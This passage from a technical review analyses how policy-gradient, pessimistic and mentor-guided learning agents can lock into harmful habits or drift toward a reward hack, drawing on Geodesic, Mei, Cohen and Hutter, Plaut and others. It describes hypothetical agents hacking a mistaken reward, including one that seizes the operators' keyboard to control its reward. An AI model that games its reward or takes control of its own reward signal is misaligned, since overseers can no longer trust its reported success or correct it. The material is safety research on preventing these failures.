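The tied items can also be whole ways of behaving. Barzdukas and colleagues model them mathematically as complete policies, each with a weight that training adjusts, and then test the idea on trained language models. Geodesic applied the same equations to motives. Its aligned and misaligned patterns of thought succeed equally often on the training tasks but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever pattern is more common at the start becomes dominant, and the record of rewards during training looks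 identical in both cases.

### When the harmful action really pays more

Geodesic also modelled a reward error. A model can complete 80 percent of its tasks honestly, so honest work gets an average reward of 0.8, while a hack that skips the task always gets 1. If the model starts with honest work at probability 0.20, the hack at 0.02, and unrewarded failures at 0.78, the average reward is 0.18. Honest work's logit then rises at 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.124 and the hack's at 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016, so honest work gains almost eight times as fast despite its lower reward.

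Honest work does not keep its lead. Suppose its probability has reached 0.98, the hack has the remaining 0.02, and failures no longer occur. The average reward is now 0.804, slightly more than the reward for honest work, so the logit for honest work falls at a rate of about 0.004 and the hack's rises at the same rate. In general, the logit for honest work starts to fall once the hack is more than four times as likely as failure, because the average reward then exceeds 0.8.

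If we run the equations forward from the starting point with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.1, honest work passes 90 percent after about 140 steps and peaks just above 99 percent somewhat before step 4,000. The hack stays below 1 percent for thousands of steps, then recovers and overtakes honest work at about step 9,500. A developer who stopped at step 3,000 would have a model that almost always works honestly, and its average reward would give no sign that further training would undo this.

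Honest work needs its head start. When Geodesic began with the two equally likely, the policy went to the hack directly.

### What sampling adds

These calculations use the exact gradient, as if the agent tried every action in proportion to its probability at each step, but real training samples a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's version, each update replaces the action's probability with its share of the sampled group, and the average reward with the group's average.

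In the reward-error example, if attempts are sampled in groups of eight and the hack has a probability of 2 percent, about 85 percent of groups contain no hack and leave its logit unchanged. A group with one hack, one honest attempt and six failures has an average reward of 1.8 / 8 = 0.225. It pushes the hack's logit up by 0.775 / 8 = 0.097 and the logit for honest work up by 0.575 / 8 = 0.072. The hack's push is about six times what it would be under the exact gradient, and it makes another hack more likely in the next groups. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups and large steps, some runs learned the hack from starting points where the exact gradient would still have produced honest work at the end of the run.

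Two equally likely actions with equal rewards remain equally likely under the exact gradient, but sampled runs drifted towards one or the other, depending on which actions were sampled early. Larger groups and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs.

Training can also settle on the slightly worse of two nearly equal actions. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied two such actions among many that are much worse. As training eliminates the bad actions, the probabilities of the two good ones rise at different rates. Unless the learning rate is very small, one of the two, determined at random, has almost all the probability by the time the bad actions have become negligible. If it is the worse one, regret grows linearly over a very long horizon. Avoiding this requires a learning rate of the order of the squared gap between the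 two rewards, so a gap ten times smaller requires a learning rate a hundred times smaller. The proof is for a continuous-time approximation, which Lattimore believes to be accurate.

An action that becomes rare enough may never come up again during training. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a small simulation with three equally correct tokens (words or word fragments). It used GRPO, a training method that scores each answer against the others in its group. By step 299, nearly all the probability was on one token, and the other two came up too rarely to recover. This happened faster when the starting probabilities were more uneven. The share of correct answers stayed high throughout, so a developer tracking only correctness would have missed the change.

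### The committal rate

Whether bad luck in sampling can trap an agent permanently depends on how quickly training commits to an action that keeps coming up. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measured this by imagining that the agent samples one action $a$ at every step forever. The *committal rate* of a training method on that action is

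$$\kappa(a) = \sup\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\right\}.$$

It is the largest power $\alpha$ for which the probability of doing anything else shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^{\alpha}$. The critical value is 1. As with a risk of disaster that shrinks over time, the outcome depends on whether the chances of trying something else add up to infinity. If the chance in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the sum is infinite and the agent is sure to try something else eventually. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$, the sum is finite and the probability of never trying anything else stays above one half.

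Mei and colleagues proved that a method with a committal rate above 1 on any worse action is not guaranteed to reach the best one. The agent may sample the worse action several times early on, become almost certain to repeat it, and never sample anything else. A low rate is necessary but not enough, since a method that never changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

The plain policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Each time the agent samples an action, the action's logit rises in proportion to $1-\pi(a)$, so the steps shrink as the action's probability approaches 1. Under natural policy gradient, a faster variant, each repetition raises the logit by at least a constant amount. The probability of any alternative therefore falls exponentially, and the committal rate is infinite. Natural policy gradient is the prototype for TRPO and PPO, two widely used training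 methods. Mei and colleagues suggest that this rapid commitment explains why the same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on its random seed. Their proofs assume positive rewards without noise.

Mei and colleagues proved that a broad class of methods with no outside information about which action is best can be certain to reach the best action or have some chance of settling on an action faster than $1/t$, but not both. A fast method can therefore settle on the wrong action by bad luck, so they recommend running it several times and keeping the best run. If the reward contains an error, though, the run with the highest observed reward is the one most likely to have found the hack.

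Under natural policy gradient with an exact gradient, each logit instead rises at the rate $r_i$, whatever the action's probability. Two actions with equal reward whose probabilities start at 2 to 1 stay at 2 to 1, so early advantages are no longer amplified. Honest work also loses the protection of its head start. In the reward-error example, the hack would catch up after about 115 steps of size 0.1 instead of 9,500.

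### Baselines and sampling from another policy

Trainers usually subtract a number, the *baseline*, from each reward before making the update. This doesn't change an exact gradient, because the effects cancel out, but when the gradient is estimated from sampled actions, the baseline determines whether the action just taken becomes more or less likely. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that the choice of baseline can change which policy the agent ends up with.

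Chung and colleagues' simplest example has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the worse action scores 0 − (−1) = 1, so each time the agent takes it, it becomes more likely. They ran natural policy gradient 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The agent ended up favouring the worse action in 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, taking the worse action would make it less likely and taking the better one would make it more likely.

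Researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing the noise in updates, but Chung and colleagues found that the baseline that reduces noise the most can be the wrong choice. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, that baseline can lie below 0.7. The second-best action then becomes more likely each time the agent takes it, and the agent can end up choosing it permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes updates noisier but prevents this. However, a trainer would have to know the rewards to choose one. Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a four-room gridworld with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Agents with low baselines settled on poor routes early, and those with the lowest baseline ended up reaching no goal.

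*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) offers a more practical remedy. It proved that natural policy gradient is certain to reach the best action if the baseline is the policy's current average reward and the learning rate is suitably controlled. As the probability of choosing the 0.7 action approaches 1, the average reward approaches 0.7, so repeating that action hardly strengthens it further. The improvement comes from making the updates less aggressive, and their variance still has no upper limit.

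Chung and colleagues traced the problem to a loop in which the policy chooses the data used to update it. One way to break the loop is *off-policy sampling*, in which a second policy chooses the actions and a correction to the rewards keeps the average update the same. If the second policy gives every action at least probability $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$, training reaches the best action for any bounded baseline, provided that $t\varepsilon_t^2$ grows without limit. A fixed 10 percent share of random actions satisfies this condition, and so does a share that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. As with epsilon-greedy, however, the agent never stops taking harmful actions.

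"Best" in all these results means highest observed reward. In Geodesic's example, honest work earns less reward than the hack, and a baseline that prevents premature commitment to honest work also makes the eventual move to the hack more certain.

### The reply that training gets there in the end

The obvious objection is that the policy gradient does not stay trapped. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under the exact gradient, the probability of every action with less than the highest reward goes to zero, wherever training starts. *Small steps no more* (2025) proved that with sampled actions and noisy rewards, the plain policy gradient still converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, however large. The proof uses the brake described above. Even if one action keeps coming up, its probability cannot approach 1 fast enough to shut out all others, so the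 agent keeps taking at least one other action. The rest of the proof shows that the agent converges to the best action.

This means that, at least in these simple problems, the plain policy gradient cannot lock in permanently and ignore an untried alternative. The greedy rule can, because it may abandon a better action forever after one unlucky trial. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.

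It also gives no time limit. Suppose we swap the roles in the reward-error example, so that a harmful action has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 20 percent, and a safe one has a reward of 1 and starts at 2 percent. The numbers are the same, so the harmful action is still at about 99 percent after 5,000 steps, and it remains if training ends there. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (2025), worked out when such delays become serious for two actions. If the learning rate is somewhat below the gap between the actions' average rewards, regret grows only logarithmically. Above the gap, it can grow much faster. With a gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, regret on some problems grows at least roughly as $T^{0.8}$ over $T$ rounds. In most of their simulation runs, the algorithm either found the better action or was still rarely choosing it at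 the end.

Small learning rates are safer but can be impractically slow. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proved that regret is logarithmic for any number of actions if the learning rate is at most

$$\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions, $n$ the number of rounds, and $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ the smallest and largest gaps to the best action. For ten actions, 10,000 rounds and gaps between 0.1 and 1, the limit is about seven millionths. No logit could then move by more than about 0.07 in the whole run, so the policy would remain close to random. The guarantee only becomes useful over far longer runs, though the condition may be stricter than necessary.

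With the plain policy gradient, lock-in comes from ties in reward, from training that ends too early, or from too few samples of the better action. More training helps with the last two. But if an error in the reward makes a hack score highest, more training makes the problem worse, because the theorem that training always finds the highest reward then implies that it always finds the hack. A model that starts out honest can stay honest for a long time, but in this theoretical setting it eventually switches to the hack if training continues.

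### How far three actions can stand for a language model

Geodesic presents its model as a source of intuitions, not as proof that language models behave this way. The model has one task, three actions and a separate logit for each action. A language model produces long sequences of tokens from parameters that all its behaviours share, so strengthening one answer also changes the probability of others. Even a simple form of sharing weakens the guarantees. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) considered actions whose logits depend on shared features, and proved convergence to the best action only under conditions on those features.

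A toy model with only three actions may also make training look more reliable than it is. Lattimore's near-tie result requires the number of actions to grow with the logarithm of the horizon, and he doubts that it holds for three. Training picks a winner at random while it eliminates many bad actions at once, and a language model has far more bad actions than a toy model.

The model may be too pessimistic in another respect. It fixes the reward for honest work at 0.8, although training also improves skill. If honest work came to succeed every time, it would earn the same reward as the hack. If it was also still more likely than the hack at that point, training would amplify its lead.

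## Proofs about agents that plan for the worst plausible case

Greedy rules and policy gradient methods favour actions that have earned high rewards so far. A pessimistic agent judges each action by how bad it might still turn out to be, given the evidence. In a bandit problem it can do this with a *lower confidence bound*, a value that the action's true average reward is unlikely to fall below. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound after $n$ trials is

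$$\bar{\mu} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average so far and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true average is lower than the bound. The upper confidence bound adds the same amount instead of subtracting it.

Suppose a harmful action has averaged 0.60 over 10,000 trials and a safe one 0.75 over 20. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

| Action | Trials | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
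|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.588 | 0.612 |
| Safe | 20 | 0.75 | 0.476 | 1.024 |

The pessimist compares the lower bounds and keeps the harmful action, while an optimist would compare the upper bounds and switch to the safe one. Even the greedy rule, which compares averages, would switch. One upper bound, 1.024, is higher than any possible reward because 20 trials leave so much uncertainty.

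Another 37 trials of the safe action with the same average would raise its lower bound just above that of the harmful one. The pessimistic agent never runs them, and each time it repeats the harmful action, that action's lower bound moves closer to 0.60. This is why Banihashem and colleagues found that pessimistic agents get stuck about as often as greedy ones. When two actions have the same average, the rule favours the one with the longer record.

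The same caution can help if the reward contains an error. Suppose the familiar action is harmless, again with an average of 0.60 over 10,000 trials, and an untried hack would pay 1 every time. The hack's lower bound would overtake the familiar action's only after nine successful trials, so a pessimist would never try it. But if an accident or an earlier policy had already produced nine successful hacks, the pessimist would adopt the hack, because it chooses the action with the highest lower bound, whether or not that action is harmful.

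The rule makes more sense when the agent cannot run trials anyway and has to learn from a fixed record. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses lower confidence bounds for that setting. It also shows that picking the most frequent action achieves a better rate in the imitation setting, where the record comes from someone who mostly chose well. A locked-in agent's record looks much the same, with one action repeated thousands of times, but in the example that action is the harmful one.

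### How the pessimistic agent chooses

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extended pessimism to environments where the same situation may never come up twice. Their agent has a list of world-models. Each one is a complete rule for which observations and rewards follow any sequence of actions, and the agent gives each a probability, which it updates after every step. To act, it ranks the models by probability and goes down the ranking until the models it has taken cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then works out, for every policy, the expected future reward in each of these models and keeps the lowest figure. Finally it follows the policy whose lowest figure is highest:

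$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of selected models, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less. An invented example with four models and two plans shows the effect of $\beta$.

| World-model | Share of belief | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
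|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that averages over all four models values the new plan at about 0.79 and adopts it. A pessimistic agent with $\beta$ = 0.85 considers only models A and B. The new plan's worst case under those models is 0.8, so this agent adopts it too. With $\beta$ = 0.95, the pessimistic agent also considers model C, which lowers the worst case to 0.1, so it stays with the familiar plan.

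An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who can choose an action in its place. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, sampling both according to its current beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

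In the example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.95, the agent is certain that the mentor would follow the new plan, and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent draws model A, the mentor's 0.9 beats the agent's 0.6 by 0.3, which exceeds the margin 15 percent of the time. For model B the chance is 10 percent, and for C and D it is zero. The agent therefore has a 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 12 percent chance of asking the mentor. If the mentor then follows the new plan and it goes well, models C and D lose probability. Once the combined probability of A and B exceeds 95 percent, the agent adopts the new plan itself.

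### What the mentor's example guarantees

Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

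The first result rules out one kind of lock-in. Suppose the delivery vans have a mentor who always uses the ring road. If the ring road earns more reward but the agent hasn't tried it, the agent can't stay on School Lane forever, because its value would remain below the mentor's. But if the two routes earn the same reward, or a reward error makes School Lane score higher, the agent can keep its harmful habit without violating the guarantee, because "value" means observed reward.

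### A theorem about events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result does not depend on the reward being right. It concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened, including harms that nobody thought to describe. They call it the *Probably Respecting Precedent* theorem. The probability that the agent never brings about $E$ for the first time, except when the mentor is choosing, is at least

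$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

In this formula, $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world-model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the initial probability of a second model, $\mu_E$, divided by $w(\mu)$. The model $\mu_E$ is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever.

Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so experience cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its initial value is at most one in a hundred. If it does not fall that far and $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always includes $\mu_E$ among the models it considers. Any plan that would immediately cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a plan with a higher worst-case value or, if there is none, lets the mentor choose.

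The zero-reward world works like the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but it stops the agent from causing new kinds of disaster instead of holding it to an arbitrary policy. A very high $\beta$ may be necessary. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99 percent guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent assigns a higher probability to the true model when it starts acting. If that probability reached one half, $1-\beta$ could be five in a million. The designers still could not directly check that $\beta$ was high enough, because they do not know which model is true.

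A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies a related idea to reward training that penalizes a model for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. An ordinary Bayesian imitator excludes only what it knows the person would never do, which may be very little in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a pessimistic imitator excludes anything the person *might* never do and asks for help when it is unsure. The cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so its chance of asking can reach 10 percent only a finite number of times. However, there may be no policy that stays close to such a strict imitator.

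### Why a harm on record is not covered

The theorem gives little protection against lock-in, because the locked-in behaviour has already happened. Let $E$ be the event that a van takes School Lane. Before the first trip, the agent has to take seriously a world $\mu_E$ in which that trip ends all reward. When the van makes the trip and delivers its 6 parcels, $\mu_E$ is ruled out. The proof no longer applies to School Lane, because taking it now has a precedent.

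If no van has ever used the ring road, the first trip there is also an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not make it unless the mentor does. The theorem applies equally to a first accident and a first attempt at something safer, so for an agent with a harmful habit, it partly guarantees that the habit will continue.

Choosing a narrower event, such as the ten-thousandth trip down School Lane, does not rescue the guarantee. The theorem covers that trip because it has never happened before, but it applies equally to the ten-thousandth trip on any other road, so it gives no reason to prefer the safer one. Under a prior that favours simple models, a world that ends at an arbitrary number of trips also has very little probability, and the agent would need to be even more pessimistic to consider it.

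The same limit applies to reward hacking. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, the reward depends on what someone types, and in another it depends on how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that finds both models plausible would expect little reward from doing so, because in the worst case the reward depends on satisfaction and the operators would be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument. It also depends on the agent never having succeeded, because full reward from an earlier seizure of the keyboard would be evidence against the satisfaction model.

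### What the proofs assume

Both sets of results require the true environment to be on the agent's list of models, and the performance results also require the mentor's policy to be on a similar list. An agent that considered every computable environment would almost certainly meet the first condition, but nobody could calculate its beliefs in practice. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent's choices, but concede that it is tractable only for very simple sets of models. If designers shorten the list to make it manageable and leave out the true environment, the safety proof no longer applies. The list must also include models that can detect the event in question within their limits on time and memory, so the theorem does not cover harms that are too hard to detect.

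The proofs also make the less obvious assumption that the real reward always stays above some positive minimum. Otherwise the agent might keep expecting zero reward and never stop asking for help. The performance results hold only in the limit, so they do not bound how many harmful trips the agent may make before it performs as well as its mentor.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) supplies such a rate with a simpler design. Its agent maximizes average expected reward rather than worst-case reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of $-L$, a large loss. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Suppose $L$ is 100 and the familiar plan is worth 0.8. A new plan that brings either 1 forever or −100 forever is worth following only if the chance of the loss is below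 about 0.2 percent. If the chance of the loss were 2 percent or more under every available plan, the best expected value would be below −1, and the agent would hand over to a mentor.

This agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for bursts that slowly get longer. A mentor with a better alternative will therefore demonstrate it even if the agent sees no reason to ask. Over $T$ steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are worse than the best mentor's by more than a fixed tolerance grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. But the schedule in the theorem requires a lot of supervision. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor is still acting about 70 percent of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

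The agent can have several mentors. It learns to match the reward of the best one, provided that it consults that mentor often enough. But it avoids causing a simple unprecedented event only until some mentor has caused it, so one careless mentor is enough to set a precedent. As with the earlier agent, the safety guarantee does not cover repetitions of a harm that has already happened.

### Mentee, which lets a mentor explore

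Handing exploration to a mentor does not require pessimism. Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem showed that an agent which must try everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated, proposed an agent called *Mentee* in the same paper. Mentee asks for help when it expects to learn a lot from watching. It keeps one set of beliefs about the world and another about the mentor's policy, and measures learning by how far these beliefs move. If $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is what happens while the mentor acts, the information gain is

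$$\sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi \mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi \mid hh')}{w(\nu,\pi \mid h)},$$

where $w(\nu,\pi \mid h)$ is the probability, given the history, that the world is $\nu$ and the mentor's policy is $\pi$.

Suppose Mentee considers two possibilities equally likely, and the mentor's next action will show which is true. Mentee then expects to gain 1 bit of information. If one possibility already has a probability of 99 percent, the expected gain is only about 0.08 bits. Mentee considers handing control to the mentor for bursts of different lengths, and is more likely to do it when it expects to learn more per step. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the total it can learn is finite too. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's.

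They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. Other squares gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor, and more than three agents that explored for themselves and fell into the traps. It handed control to the mentor on 6.7 percent of steps. The mentor's policy was easy to learn here because Mentee assumed from the start that the mentor picked evenly among some fixed set of directions in each square.

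Mentee's mentor can be poor at the task, as this one was, as long as designers can trust it not to cause the harm they fear. The mentor doesn't have to recognize danger. Cohen and colleagues think an overseer who could spot and block every risky action would be a better solution, but they also think that in complex environments people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated or unfamiliar for them to try.

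The weakness is that Mentee maximizes expected reward when it acts for itself, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a bad generalization could still lead it to destruction. Even if the mentor never hacks the reward, Mentee will do so if it predicts that a hack will yield more reward than anything the mentor does. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it only sets a minimum for observed reward, which the hack exceeds.

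### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already advised it. The agent does not use probabilities over whole worlds. In the paper, a catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and the overall chance of avoiding one is the product of the chances in each round. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each of 1,000 rounds therefore has only a 37 percent chance of getting through all of them. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and the aim is for this difference to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Ordinary sublinear regret would not be enough, because it lets total losses keep growing.

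The agent can reuse old advice because of an assumption called *local generalization*, that advice from one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $x$ and $x'$ are two situations, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $\mu(x, a)$ the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $x$, then

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually be good for a 3.1 mm spot as well.

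Even with this assumption, the aim cannot be achieved in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section doesn't help with any other. An agent that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds has to guess in most sections. Local generalization keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but the risks add up over many rounds. In the worst case the agent's regret approaches 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

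The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent asks the mentor at random times and uses the answers to learn which policy the mentor follows. Before each action, it also checks whether the mentor recommended that action in an earlier situation close enough to the current one, and asks again if not. The learning limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits the damage from each departure. Together they make both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

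This agent never observes a reward, so past reward cannot lock it into any behaviour, and it cannot hack its reward. But its behaviour depends entirely on the mentor's. If the mentor sends every van down School Lane, the agent learns to do so too. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be suboptimal, but argue that high-stakes applications need one who is almost always safe over the whole run. They also argue that it may be better to avoid an application where no such mentor exists.

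The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in this way. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can, even if mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the environment. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a pit is still compared with a mentor who started outside it. The shortfall and the number of questions the agent asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

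However, they do not grow much more slowly. Over $T$ rounds, with situations described by $n$ numbers, the bound on both is roughly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers and a million rounds, that is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The rate would fall to one question per ten rounds only after about $10^{22}$ rounds. Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected beforehand could improve these figures substantially. Their agent must also measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing detector can do.

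Their guarantee is only that the agent will do as well as its mentor, which doesn't help if the mentor has missed a better option. According to them, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can learn to earn the highest possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Such an agent could find out whether an untried alternative is better, even if its mentor rarely chose the better option. Kosoy's proof applies to a finite number of situations and a finite number of hypotheses about the world.

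### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to consult. An agent without one faces what Plaut and colleagues call the Heaven or Hell problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the agent abstain. In each round, the agent either follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit, or abstains and gets exactly 0.

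They proved that some caution is necessary, because an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if situations can be extreme enough. They also proved that caution sometimes cannot succeed. When every situation is far from the familiar ones, an agent risks an enormous loss if it acts even once, but may miss a reward in every round if it never acts. Their algorithm acts within a trusted region around familiar situations, unless the evidence there already shows that acting is harmful. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

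The method requires that doing nothing is always safe, which is true of a parked delivery van but not of an aircraft in flight. It also assumes that the existing policy does well in familiar situations. An agent that abstains doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted, so outside the trusted region it can get stuck doing nothing. Inside that region, "harmful" means a negative reward. A van that delivers 6 parcels down School Lane earns a positive reward, so nothing in the algorithm would stop it.

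## Experiments with pessimism on recorded data and learned reward models

The pessimistic agents in these proofs need beliefs about complete models of the world, which nobody can compute except in very small problems. Engineers have therefore tested simpler forms of pessimism on agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and on language models trained with a learned reward model.

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a new policy from a record of situations, actions and rewards, usually produced by people or an earlier policy, without acting itself. This suits tasks where experiments would be expensive or dangerous, but the agent can't check its estimate of an action's value by trying the action.

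Many such agents train a neural network to estimate each action's *Q-value*, the total future reward to expect after taking it. For actions missing from the record, these estimates are guesses. Suppose ten such actions are all worth 5, and each guess is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 8. The highest guess will average about 7.5, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will choose that action. If the agent could try the action, it would soon learn that it is worth 5. Offline, the error stays, and it spreads because the network's estimates for earlier actions depend on its estimates for later ones.

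### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by lowering the values of actions that the record rarely contains. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of steps from the record, each with a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation.
2. For each step, compute a target $y$, which is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the action that the current policy would take next.
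3. Move the Q-values of recorded actions towards their targets. At the same time, lower the Q-values of whichever actions the network rates highly and raise those of recorded actions.
4. Make actions with higher Q-values more likely under the policy.

Step 3 minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

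where $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ is the share of the record in which action $a$ follows situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

In the delivery example, suppose 90 percent of recorded trips used School Lane and averaged 6 parcels, and 10 percent used the ring road and averaged 8. With $\alpha$ = 1, the formula gives School Lane a value of 6.27 and the ring road 5.60. The agent therefore stays on School Lane, even though the ring road averaged more parcels, and it does so whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.45. A record ten times as long with the same proportions would give the same result unless the designers reduced $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues proved that with more data, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough to prevent overestimates.

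Conservative Q-learning can still improve on the recorded behaviour when good behaviour is common enough in the record. On a record that mixed random and expert movements of a simulated walking robot, it scored 91.1, where 100 is about expert level, while plain imitation scored 0.7. More recent work tries to reduce excessive pessimism. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimated values from longer stretches of the record, which kept the estimates closer to the value of the recorded policy. They also proved that their agent earns at least as much observed reward as the policy that produced the record.

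### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

A pessimistic agent's behaviour can depend more on its recorded data than on its reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in recorded data from simulated robots with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, on 15 datasets of robots that walk, hop or run and on 15 robot-arm tasks.

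One of the robots, the hopper, has to move forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had produced the recorded data, and kept the robot upright for longer. A few beat agents trained on the true reward.

The explanation is that the recordings stopped when the hopper fell. A pessimistic agent gives a low value to anything outside the record, including whatever comes after a fall. It therefore prefers behaviour that it can continue for a long time without leaving the record, and for the hopper this means hopping well. Li and colleagues call this the *survival instinct*. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves

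$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to}\quad \pi \text{ staying within the recorded situations and actions},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the record, right or wrong. If every policy that stays within the record is good, a wrong reward does little damage.

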